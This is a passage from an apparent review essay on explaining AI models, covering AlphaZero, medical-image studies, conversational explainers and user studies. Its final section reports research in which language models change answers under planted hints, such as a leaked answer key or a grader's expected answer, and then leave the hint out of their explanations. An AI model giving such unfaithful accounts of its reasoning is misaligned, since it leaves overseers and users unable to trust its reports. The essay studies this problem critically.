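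The puzzles are also a simulation test of AlphaZero's moves, but a strong player can do well on it just by finding good moves. And the grandmasters didn't explain how AlphaZero decides. The researchers themselves described some of the concepts, but they warn that their descriptions may be incomplete.

A more direct check is to strengthen a concept inside the network and see whether the moves change. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues did this with concepts that people had already labelled, such as making use of a vacant square. When they shifted the activations towards a concept's weights, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. This is evidence that the method can find concepts that affect AlphaZero's play. They didn't run the test on the new concepts, so there is no causal evidence for those.

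### Telling sex from a photograph of the eye

Neural networks can often tell whether a photograph of a retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, came from a man or a woman. Ophthalmologists can't normally do this. In *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, Delavari and colleagues (2023) trained and tested a network on 4,746 photographs to look for the differences. They used heat maps to suggest where men's and women's retinas might differ, then measured many properties of the retina.

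If researchers test 20 properties at the usual 5% threshold, they can expect one false positive even when no real differences exist. To reduce this problem, the team used 100 new photographs to shortlist properties and another 400 for the final test. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* reports that the area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was darker in men, and that men's retinal blood vessels had more branches and junctions.

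These differences were small, between 0.24 and 0.30 standard deviations, with p-values from 0.014 to 0.023. If four or more properties reached the final test, none of the three results would pass a Bonferroni correction, a strict standard that divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The findings are plausible but need replication.

The differences are also too small to explain how a network tells the sexes apart so well. If the measurements follow bell curves, the best cut-off on any one of them would classify only about 56% of people correctly. Combining all three would reach about 59% if they were independent, but the numbers of branches and junctions almost certainly depend on each other. A network described in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs* (2021) classified 85.4% of healthy eyes correctly.

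*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, the published version of Delavari's study (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues), also tested whether people could learn to see the differences. *Using AI to find retinal biomarkers for patient sex* (Bownds, 2023) quotes the results. Before training, 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than 31 non-experts. After training, their performance rose by 2.63 standard deviations. This could be a modest gain in accuracy if people's scores vary little. If the standard deviation is 4 percentage points, for example, it would be a rise from 50% to about 60.5%.

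The training result supports the claim that men's and women's retinas differ visibly. *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), a press account by Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute, also presents the research as revealing how the AI behaves. Measuring retinas can't establish that, so the researchers would need to change the photographs, for example by lightening the area around the optic disc, and see whether the network's answers change.

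The 2021 network's accuracy fell to 69.4% on eyes with disease of the fovea, the centre of the retina. Its developers suggest that the fovea is important to its decisions, but this evidence is indirect, and diseased eyes may differ in other ways too. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features behind sex prediction as elusive, even with heat maps and measurements.

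The same group has since applied the approach to disease. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) looked for differences in how diabetes damages men's and women's eyes. They selected 2,967 photographs and matched the sexes for age, ethnicity and severity of disease, among other things, so a network couldn't distinguish them just because the men were older or sicker.

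But matching can't remove the differences between healthy male and female eyes. A network might recognize that a diabetic patient is male from the dark area around his optic disc, and doctors would learn nothing new about diabetes from that. To support a discovery about the disease, researchers need to show that a difference between the sexes is larger in diabetic eyes than in healthy ones. If they also claim that the network uses that feature, they need to change it in the photographs and show that the output changes.

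### Recognising race in X-rays

Sometimes experts can't find the pattern a model uses. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Radiologists generally believe that they can't see this in an X-ray. On chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data, the networks achieved an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

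The researchers then tested one possible explanation after another.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Body-mass index alone, no image | 0.55 |
| Body size | X-rays of people with similar body-mass index | 0.92–0.99 |
| Disease | Diagnoses alone, no image | 0.52–0.61 |
| Disease | X-rays with no disease found | 0.91–0.95 |
| Breast density | Density and age, no image | 0.61, against 0.81 with the mammogram |
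| Bone density | X-rays without the bone density information, Black patients | 0.945 and 0.960 |
| Several characteristics together | Age, sex, disease and body size, no image | 0.64–0.65 |
| Areas marked by heat maps | X-rays with those areas hidden | 0.67 or more |

Some of these tests measure how well a characteristic predicts race without the image. A low score means that the characteristic isn't enough to explain the network's performance. Other tests remove the characteristic from the images or hold it constant. If the AUC stays high, the network can predict race without it.

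But a network may use something it doesn't need. In most cases, one ninth of an X-ray was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image, and removing any single ninth made little difference. Body size, bone density and disease could each contribute to the network's prediction without being essential. For the same reason, flipping one field at a time missed both causes of the loan applicant's refusal.

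Gichoya and colleagues also degraded the images. Networks still performed well after a filter removed so much of the broad structure that people could no longer make out any anatomy. The networks did better than chance even on images of 4 × 4 pixels. The information therefore seems to be spread across the image, in both fine and coarse detail. The researchers accept that a combination of characteristics could be partly responsible, but they couldn't identify any that explained the performance.

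The researchers' discovery that medical images contain information about a patient's race is well supported, because the networks could also identify race in images from other hospitals. The researchers still can't explain how the networks do this, so a developer who wants to stop a diagnostic model from using race doesn't know what to remove from the images.

The networks may also recognise race from the way staff take an X-ray. Differences between machines or hospitals are unlikely to be the main cause, because networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital still recognised race well. However, staff can use the same machine with different exposure, positioning or framing, and these choices could vary between groups of patients. Researchers could test this by changing the brightness or framing of an X-ray and checking whether the predicted race changes. Gichoya and colleagues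 found that performance fell on digitised copies of X-rays but stayed above chance. How an image is captured therefore affects the networks, but this test doesn't show which settings matter or whether they differ by race.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) offers an explanation of how networks predict race from ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but they predicted race less accurately, and their race predictions didn't carry over well between institutions. The experiments suggest that the networks were using a shortcut, predicting other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data. Race prediction from X-rays did hold up at other hospitals, so this explanation may not apply to X-rays.

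## Questioning a model through a conversational interface

The knot, chess and X-ray studies all depended on people who could write code for each new test. A doctor who wants to question a diagnostic model usually can't. A dashboard of charts and controls requires no programming, but she still has to know which chart to use for her question and how to read it. A conversational explainer lets her type the question in ordinary words.

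*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a conversational interface for models that classify rows of a table, such as patient records. In the main example, the model takes eight numbers about a patient and predicts whether the patient has diabetes. The model can't produce text, so a separate program, TalkToModel, queries it and describes the results in words. A mistake in that program can give the user a false account of the model even if she asks sensible questions.

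### How one question becomes an answer

In a sample conversation, a user asks how important body-mass index (BMI) is for the model's predictions about patients over thirty. TalkToModel produces its answer in three steps.

1. A language model parses the question, which means translating it into a command that software can run. Here the command is roughly important(filter(data, age, 30, >), bmi). It tells the software to keep only patients older than 30 and work out how important BMI is for them.
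2. The software runs the command. It calculates an attribution for each feature and ranks the features.
3. The program puts the result into a prewritten sentence. The reply is that BMI ranks 2.86 on average among the eight features, where 1 is the most important, and that it is "highly important".

Other commands change a value, search for counterfactual inputs, or summarise the cases the model gets wrong. Another reapplies the previous filter, so the user can ask a follow-up question about "those patients".

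The parser can misread the question in the first step. Slack and colleagues tested their parsers on questions that crowd workers had rephrased, between 146 and about 200 for each of three datasets. The best parser produced exactly the right command for 64% to 77% of them. For questions that needed a combination of operations missing from the training examples, the figure fell to between 24% and 51%. The test is strict because it counts a command as wrong if it is written differently, even when it does the same thing.

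TalkToModel lets its parser produce only valid commands. This prevents crashes, but it also means a misread question can get a fluent answer to a different question. For example, if the parser drops the age filter, the user learns how BMI ranks among all patients. The replies restate the group they describe, so an attentive user may notice the mistake.

*SimXAI* (2026) replaced TalkToModel's conversational component with a new one. Across 30 completed sessions, users answered more questions correctly with the new version, and 80% preferred it.

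The second step depends on the attribution method. TalkToModel chooses between LIME, which it runs with four different settings, and SHAP. SHAP averages a feature's contribution over the different orders in which the features could be added, much as the pathology study did for stain and tissue. To choose between the resulting explanations, the software adds small random changes to the features each one ranks highest and measures how far the model's output moves:

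score = Σ average |f(x) − f(x with the top k features disturbed)|,

where f(x) is the model's output for patient x and the sum runs from k = 1 to half the number of features. The explanation with the highest score wins, because the features it ranks highest have the most effect on the output. In a separate check on the diabetes data, disturbing the top half of the features moved the output by 0.107 on average when the software chose the explanation, compared with 0.083 for SHAP alone and about 0.07 for LIME. But the software can only choose the best of five explanations, and all five may miss something.

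The wording can mislead too. "Highly important" describes a rank, and the third of eight features could matter far less than the first two. The user also can't tell from the reply whether a higher BMI raises or lowers the predicted risk. They may also read too much into an accurate reply, for example by concluding that losing weight would protect these patients from diabetes. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) uses further conversation to help people recognise interpretations that an explanation doesn't support.

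Some questions can be answered without an attribution method. The same user asks what would happen if every patient over thirty had a BMI ten points higher. The software changes the values and queries the model again, and the share of these patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. If the parser has interpreted the question correctly, this answer is a fact about the model's outputs. Someone who wants to know the decision rule can rely on such answers more than on importance rankings.

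Broad questions are harder to answer well. Slack and colleagues checked TalkToModel's commands against 31 typical questions, drawn from interviews with designers of AI products, and found a command for 30 of them. One of the questions is about the system's overall logic, and the matching command returns each feature's importance and how the features interact. For the loan model from the first example, a perfect ranking would put steady job, savings and missed payment level at the top, with the other seven fields at zero. But a model that approved anyone who met at least two of the three conditions would give the same ranking. The two models disagree about 384 of the 1,024 possible applicants, so a questioner who knew the ranking could still guess the wrong rule, with a fidelity of only 62.5%.

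### Looking up answers

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard. They recruited 45 health-care workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 people who had studied it at graduate level. Everyone answered ten multiple-choice questions about the diabetes model, five with each tool, and could choose "could not determine".

The health-care workers got about 79% of all the questions right with TalkToModel and about 49% with the dashboard. With TalkToModel, they answered 86% of the questions and got 92% of those right. The machine-learning group got 94% right with TalkToModel and 46% with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. Nearly half of the health-care workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for a single patient, which required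 them to find the right tab, select the patient and compare the features.

These are large differences, but the quiz tested how well people could look up information. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for patient 49, and participants could ask TalkToModel that almost word for word. Three of the five questions in each set were about importance, and answers to those can only be marked against the output of an attribution method. Someone could therefore get full marks even if the attributions misdescribed the model. Participants never had to predict the model's output for a new patient without help.

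### Loan decisions with an assistant

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment on what people do with the answers. Each of 306 participants, recruited online, judged ten loan applications with eleven features each. For each application, participants first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw a model's advice and made a final decision. The advice was right for seven of the ten applications.

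One group saw only the advice. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, counterfactual inputs and a what-if tool. Two more groups got the same explanations from a scripted assistant, which they questioned by clicking buttons and filling in values. For one of these groups, the assistant also prompted participants to compare the explanations with their own reasons. The last group could type anything to an agent based on the language model GPT-4, which selected an explanation method and generated a description of the result.

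| | Correct final decisions | Agreed with the advice | Switched when wrong and the advice was right | Kept a right answer when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted assistant | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% |
| Scripted assistant, with the user's reasons | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
| Language-model agent | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% |

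The last column measures resistance to over-reliance. All four groups with explanations scored significantly lower on it than the group that got only the advice. Judging by the reported averages and standard deviations, the dashboard group scored about 0.6 standard deviations below the advice-only group, and the language-model group scored about 0.5 below the dashboard group. The difference between the dashboard and the scripted assistants could have been due to chance. Explanations didn't significantly improve the final decisions, and every group averaged below the 70% it would have scored by always following the advice.

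Each person's score in the last column is based on at most three loans, since the advice was wrong only three times. He and colleagues added the language-model group in a follow-up, so its members may have differed from those in the other groups from the start. The result is a good reason to worry about fluent assistants, but the experiment needs repeating with random assignment.

The results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the conversational assistant led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. The dashboard and the scripted assistants didn't differ significantly on trust or on any measure of understanding. On trust, people with the dashboard or a scripted assistant did find the model more understandable and predictable than people who saw only the advice.

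The language-model group did significantly worse than the other three groups with explanations on the only objective measure of understanding. This measure compared the three features each participant named as most important with SHAP's ranking. Yet the group had opened SHAP explanations more often than the groups with scripted assistants. He and colleagues suggest that fluent answers gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, the feeling that they understood more than they did.

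The measure is flawed, however, because participants named the features that had influenced their own decisions, not the ones they thought the model used. They could therefore score low despite knowing exactly how the model decided, if they disagreed with its method, or score high without learning anything, if they had always judged loans by the same features.

### Predicting the model after a dialogue

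*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) used a simulation test instead. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on features such as age and occupation. Participants first made predictions for a set of people using only their own knowledge. They then saw the model's outputs and explanations for slightly altered versions of those people, and after each one they predicted the output for a further variation. Finally, they predicted the model's outputs for the original set without help.

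Half the participants read a report with all the explanations. The other half could get the same explanations one at a time by clicking on questions, such as what would happen if a particular feature changed. The questions were ready-made, so parsing errors were impossible.

The two groups did about equally well in the first test, but the dialogue group did significantly better in the last (p = 0.004). Mindlin and colleagues give no effect size, but their test statistic implies that a random member of the dialogue group would outscore one from the report group about 65% of the time. The groups didn't differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the model, how confident they were, or how well they predicted the variations during the learning phase.

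This is the best evidence here that questioning a model through a dialogue helps people predict it, but the analysis covers only 107 of the 200 people recruited. The researchers had added a meaningless feature called "Work Life Balance" and, among other exclusions, removed anyone who gave it as a reason in the final test. This could bias the comparison, because if one format led more people to make this mistake, it would lose more of its weakest participants. The final groups were almost equal in size (53 and 54), which suggests this didn't happen but doesn't rule it out.

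The experiment also can't show why the dialogue helped. Choosing the questions may have made people think harder, or they may have found it easier to read one explanation at a time. A third group that saw the explanations one at a time in a fixed order would have separated the two causes.

Mindlin and colleagues then compared the 15 people in the dialogue group who improved most with 15 who didn't improve at all. Those who improved asked more questions, especially about the effect of changing a single feature. They typically began by asking which features mattered most. Yet both sets rated the questions about changing a feature as the least useful. This doesn't prove that these questions caused the improvement, since more motivated people may have asked more questions of every kind. But it is a reason not to judge questions by how useful people find them.

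### Finding the faults in a bicycle model

If a model is often wrong, a questioner may care more about knowing when to ignore its outputs than about reproducing them. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues tested this in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), using a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, time and date. They deliberately trained it on too little data, so it learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind.

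The 42 participants all saw graphs of how each feature contributed to the predictions. Some could also question an assistant based on a language model, while the others had a fixed list of questions and answers about reading the graphs. Everyone practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and learned the true number of rentals after each. They then predicted rentals for new cases without the assistant, the list or any feedback. Finally, they answered eight multiple-choice questions about how the model behaved and eight about where it was most wrong. The researchers marked the last eight by comparing the model with one trained on the full data.

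| | Conversational assistant | Fixed questions and answers | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model |
| Questions about the model's behaviour | 50% | 47% | 20% for guessing |
| Questions about its weak regions | 34% | 31% | 17% for guessing |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. If the groups were about the same size, the test statistics imply that the assistant raised scores on the model's behaviour by about 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.8. That range includes both a useful benefit and some harm, so Kruschel and colleagues go too far when they say that they wouldn't expect a much larger sample to change the result. The experiment also had no group without assistance, so it can't show whether either kind of assistance helped.

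The participants' average prediction error was about 18% lower than the model's. But they correctly answered only about half of the questions about its behaviour, even though they had seen graphs of how each feature affected its predictions. Someone who knows that few people cycle in a gale can correct the model's predictions without learning much about the model. Kruschel and colleagues therefore warn against treating accurate predictions as direct evidence of comprehension.

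### Which scores show knowledge of the rule

The studies measured different things, and most of the measures allow a good score without knowledge of the decision rule.

| Measure | Effect of conversation | How to score well without knowing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rating one's own understanding | No clear difference in He and colleagues or Mindlin and colleagues | Find the explanations convincing |
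| Looking up facts about the model | Much better in Slack and colleagues | Read the answer on the screen |
| Naming the features SHAP ranks highest | Worse with the language-model agent in He and colleagues | Already judge loans by those features |
| Predicting the model's outputs | Better in Mindlin and colleagues | Guess from general knowledge or similar cases |
| Predicting the true outcome | No clear difference in Kruschel and colleagues | Know the subject |
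| Finding where the model is wrong | No clear difference in Kruschel and colleagues | Notice a few patterns that make no sense |

People's ratings of their own understanding are the weakest evidence. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts explaining a model's decisions, with and without text written by a language model. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 on five-point scales. But text that misread a chart could have had the same effect, and Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't measure understanding objectively. In He and colleagues' loan study, people who felt the explanations helped them understand the important features agreed with the advice more often (a correlation of 0.25). They were no more accurate (0.05), and they were less likely to keep a correct answer when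 the advice was wrong (−0.29).

A person who finds a model's errors knows something about the model, but possibly only about the inputs where it errs. She might know that the bicycle model is wrong about strong wind and have no idea how it treats temperature. To find errors, she also needs to know how many people actually rent bicycles, so a low score could mean that she understands the model but not the demand.

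The most direct test of whether someone knows the model's decision rule is to ask them to predict its outputs, and Kruschel and colleagues' questions about the model's behaviour come close to this. The predictions have to match the model's actual outputs. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) points out that they may instead match what the explanation implies, and someone who has learned a wrong explanation perfectly will repeat its mistakes.

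Even Mindlin and colleagues' simulation test supports only a limited claim. The test cases differed in only a few features from cases whose outputs participants had seen, and the researchers didn't choose them to distinguish between rival rules. A participant with the wrong rule could therefore have done well, just as someone using the home-ownership rule would on the bank's real applicants.

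## Asking a language model to explain itself

Unlike the diabetes model behind TalkToModel, a language model can put its own decisions into words. If a bank uses one to judge loan applications, the questioner can ask why it refused an applicant, and it will give a reason in ordinary English.

A language model writes text piece by piece, computing each piece from all the text before it. Unlike MYCIN, it has no record of rules to consult when asked for a reason, so it computes the reason the same way it computed the decision. Because it learned from text in which people explain their own decisions, it may give the reason a person would have given, whether or not that reason affected the decision.

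The timing of an explanation also matters. Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers train reasoning models to do this at length. The chain of thought becomes part of the input for the answer, so it can influence the answer, unlike a post-hoc explanation, which the model writes afterwards. But even a chain of thought can omit something that shaped both the reasoning and the answer.

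### Changing a factor and reading the explanation

The standard test of faithfulness has four steps.

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with an added hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer B.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to B.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to the prompts for a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Some prompts suggested an answer, and in others the answers to the worked examples followed a positional pattern. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the explanations gave arguments about the question and never mentioned the features.

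Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave six kinds of hint to two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of the six hints, which always pointed to a wrong answer. One kind of hint moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. It changed few answers and added no text for the model to mention in its explanation, so the table shows only the other five.

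| Hint | Answers changed | Explanations that passed, first scoring | Explanations that passed, second scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose B in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give B as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
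| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

In the first scoring, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second scoring accepted any explanation containing a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and a panel of three language models judged the rest.

The two scoring methods disagree most about the professor hint, probably because a model can mention the professor's opinion in its explanation and then argue for B on other grounds. Such an explanation passes the second method but not the first. Young concludes from the first method that models are least open about social pressure, meaning the professor and the earlier conversation. The results of the second method don't support this, because the professor hint has the highest rate of all.

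On the first scoring, rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and were almost unrelated to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the 2025 test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and different scoring. A single percentage is therefore of little use for judging a model unless the reader also knows the hints and the scoring method.

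The procedure could also make models look less faithful than they are. Any edit to a prompt can change a close decision, so some answers will have moved to B for reasons unrelated to the hint. In those cases, an explanation that leaves out the hint is correct.

Users often see only the final answer, not the reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler possibility is that a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. In either case, a questioner who can read only the final answer will usually see no mention of the hint.

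### Whether an omission makes an explanation false

The explanation "she missed a payment" is true but incomplete for the loan applicant who also had no savings. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result with three small language models, whose explanations omitted the hint at least 80% of the time when it had changed the answer.

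They then kept the hint but replaced the model's reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to the original answer. This happened for more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful explanations in many set-ups, and for 60% in one. A hint can affect the answer through the reasoning, for instance by leading the model to write a one-sided argument for B, which then leads it to answer B. The argument is a cause of the answer, so it isn't a mere rationalisation, but its reader still wouldn't know that the professor's opinion was behind it.

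Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of k explanations would mention the hint. For the professor hint, that chance reached nearly 90% for one model with 16 explanations but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints hidden in the question's data or in visual marks, extra explanations made little difference. They see the rise for the professor hint as evidence that the single explanations were incomplete, since an unfaithful model would keep omitting the hint.

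That reading is generous, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its explanations will, by the rare-behaviour formula, mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time. Most of its explanations still leave out a factor that changed the answer. A questioner should ask for an explanation several times, because a later one may reveal something the first left out. Even if none of them mentions a factor, she can't rule it out.

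### Predicting answers to changed questions

Another test uses no hints and measures whether a model's written explanation helps a reader predict its answers. The reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a changed question. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call this kind of simulation test counterfactual simulatability.

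In the paper's main example, GPT-4 answers that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answers that pork belly is not hard to find. The explanation is sensible but misleads the reader about what the model will do.

Chen and colleagues measure two things. Precision is the share of changed questions on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer, counting only questions for which the explanation implies an answer. Generality is the variety of those questions:

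generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions.

One of their similarity measures ignores common words like "can" and divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. The table shows five changed questions, with invented answers.

| Changed question | Reader's prediction | Model's answer |
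|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | yes | yes |
| Can owls fly? | yes | yes |
| Can penguins fly? | yes | no |
| Can parrots cross rivers? | yes | yes |
| Can bats fly? | none | yes |

The explanation implies nothing about bats, so that question doesn't count. The reader is right about three of the other four, which gives a precision of 75%. Those four questions make six pairs. The three pairs among the sparrow, owl and penguin questions each share one word, "fly", out of three, so their similarity is 1/3. The parrot question shares no words with the others, so its three pairs score 0. The average similarity is 1/6 and the generality is about 0.83. Replacing the parrot question with "Can pigeons fly?" would lower the generality to 0.67.

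If precision were the only measure, an explanation that says very little could score well. "Eagles can fly because eagles are able to fly" might let a reader perfectly predict the model's answers about golden eagles and bald eagles, but it wouldn't help with any other bird.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes/no questions that require several facts, and had crowd workers read the explanations. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Reasoning written before the answer was no more precise than explanations written afterwards. Precision barely correlated with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01 to 0.02), although people agreed moderately with one another about plausibility (0.38). Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make them more predictive.

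Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people predict the answers without an explanation, so their figures don't show how much the explanations helped.

The same approach can work when the model writes free text. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), the reader infers a range of possible outputs, and the prediction counts as correct if the model's output falls within it.

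### What readers gain from the explanations

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. They recruited 28 university student volunteers and used 50 yes/no questions of the same kind, each with seven changed versions. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to the original question and predicted its answer to a changed one. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

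Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. Hong and Roth report no significance test, and a gain this small could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Participants also wrote down how they had made each prediction, and Hong and Roth picked out four patterns.

- An explanation helped when it stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the changed question. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives school lunches to eligible pupils. A participant inferred from the eligibility condition that GPT-4 would think few pupils were guaranteed a lunch.
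- If the changed question was almost the same as the original, people expected the same answer and were usually right, so the explanation had little to add.
- Sometimes the changed question reversed a condition that the explanation didn't cover. One participant read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737 "if all conditions align" and couldn't tell what GPT-4 would say once the conditions changed.
- Some explanations contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the new answer. An explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs led one participant to a prediction about police officers. In cases of this kind, people abandoned a correct prediction for a wrong one.

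These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each pattern was. The first suggests that a questioner should look for a stated criterion that she can check by applying it to a new case.

Hong and Roth also used two language models as readers. The models' gains look much larger than people's, averaging about 15 points for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. In one set-up, the stronger model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%. It attempted 92% of the questions, up from 77%, while its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 86% to 88%. Most of the gain came from attempting more questions, since the overall score would have reached 79% even if accuracy on attempted questions had stayed at 86%. The models' predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time,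 so they were poor substitutes for human readers.

Mayne and colleagues make the best case for self-explanations. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions drawn from records about health, employment, income and marketing, and on a set of moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped five language models predict its answers to slightly changed cases. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

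The predictors might have learned only general facts about heart disease or incomes from these explanations. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped the predictors more, even when the other model was stronger, so they must contain something specific to the model that wrote them.

Mayne and colleagues attribute this to privileged self-knowledge, but it could also happen without any. If a model tends to give the same reasons and the same answers for similar cases, its reasons will predict its answers even if it has no access to its own computation. An explanation can predict most outputs while naming the wrong feature, as the home-ownership rule did in the loan example. Such an explanation may still be enough for someone who only needs to know what the model will do next.

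A model's explanation can also be badly misleading. Depending on the model examined, between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, with the highest rates in the smallest models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men, although its explanation had given no sign that sex mattered.

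This example isn't typical, though. In the income task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the changed case differed in education, and no more common when it differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the explanations mislead mainly because models have trouble describing how they use the relevant features, rather than because they hide social bias.

### Giving one model's reasoning to another

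If an explanation contains enough information to reach the answer, another model should be able to use it to reach the same answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested this in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* with five reasoning models and 100 medical calculations, such as working out a clinical score from a patient's notes. They took one model's reasoning, used another language model to delete any statement of the answer, and inserted the remaining text where a second model would normally write its own reasoning.

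Agreement between the models rose from a baseline of 25% to as much as 66%. On a second task, in which models inferred an instruction from examples, it rose from 54% to 62%. In some cases, the models agreed on the same wrong answer. GPT-OSS-20B got 43% of the medical calculations right with its own reasoning but only 24% with reasoning from the smallest model. The smallest model improved from 14% to 26% with GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning.

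Pal and colleagues also trained a small model further on these calculations. Afterwards, other models given its reasoning agreed with each other 39% of the time, up from 11%, but they were no more accurate (29%, compared with 30% before). The 15 computer science and health researchers who took part in a survey tended to prefer the reasoning that produced more agreement. The survey covered only four ways of generating the reasoning, and participants rated the texts without having to use them.

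These results show that the written reasoning strongly influences whichever model reads it, so a doctor can't check a model's calculation by giving its reasoning to a second model and seeing whether the two agree. The results don't show that the first model reached its answer by that reasoning, since a complete textbook derivation would lead every model to the same answer whoever wrote it.

### Comparing stated reasons with a readable model's

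*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) compares language models' reasons with those of a model simple enough to read. The task is to predict whether a clinical trial will finish or stop early, based on its plan.

The readable model, called a probe, is built on the internal activations of a small language model. Software called a sparse autoencoder splits these activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model names each feature, and Shen keeps a name only if a second language model can use it to pick out the passages that activate the feature. The probe then computes

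log-odds = b + Σ wⱼzⱼ,

where zⱼ is 1 if the plan contains concept j and 0 otherwise, wⱼ is the concept's weight and b is a constant. A weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, because e^0.7 is about 2. To explain a prediction, the probe lists the concepts with the largest weights and quotes the passage that most strongly activates each one. Like MYCIN's explanations, this is a translation of the calculation itself, although a concept's name may describe it imperfectly.

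Shen asked two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, to make the same kind of prediction for 250 trials and quote up to five passages as evidence. Shen then deleted the quoted passages, measured how much the prediction changed, and divided this by the change after deleting random passages of similar length. A ratio of 1 means the quoted passages mattered no more than random ones.

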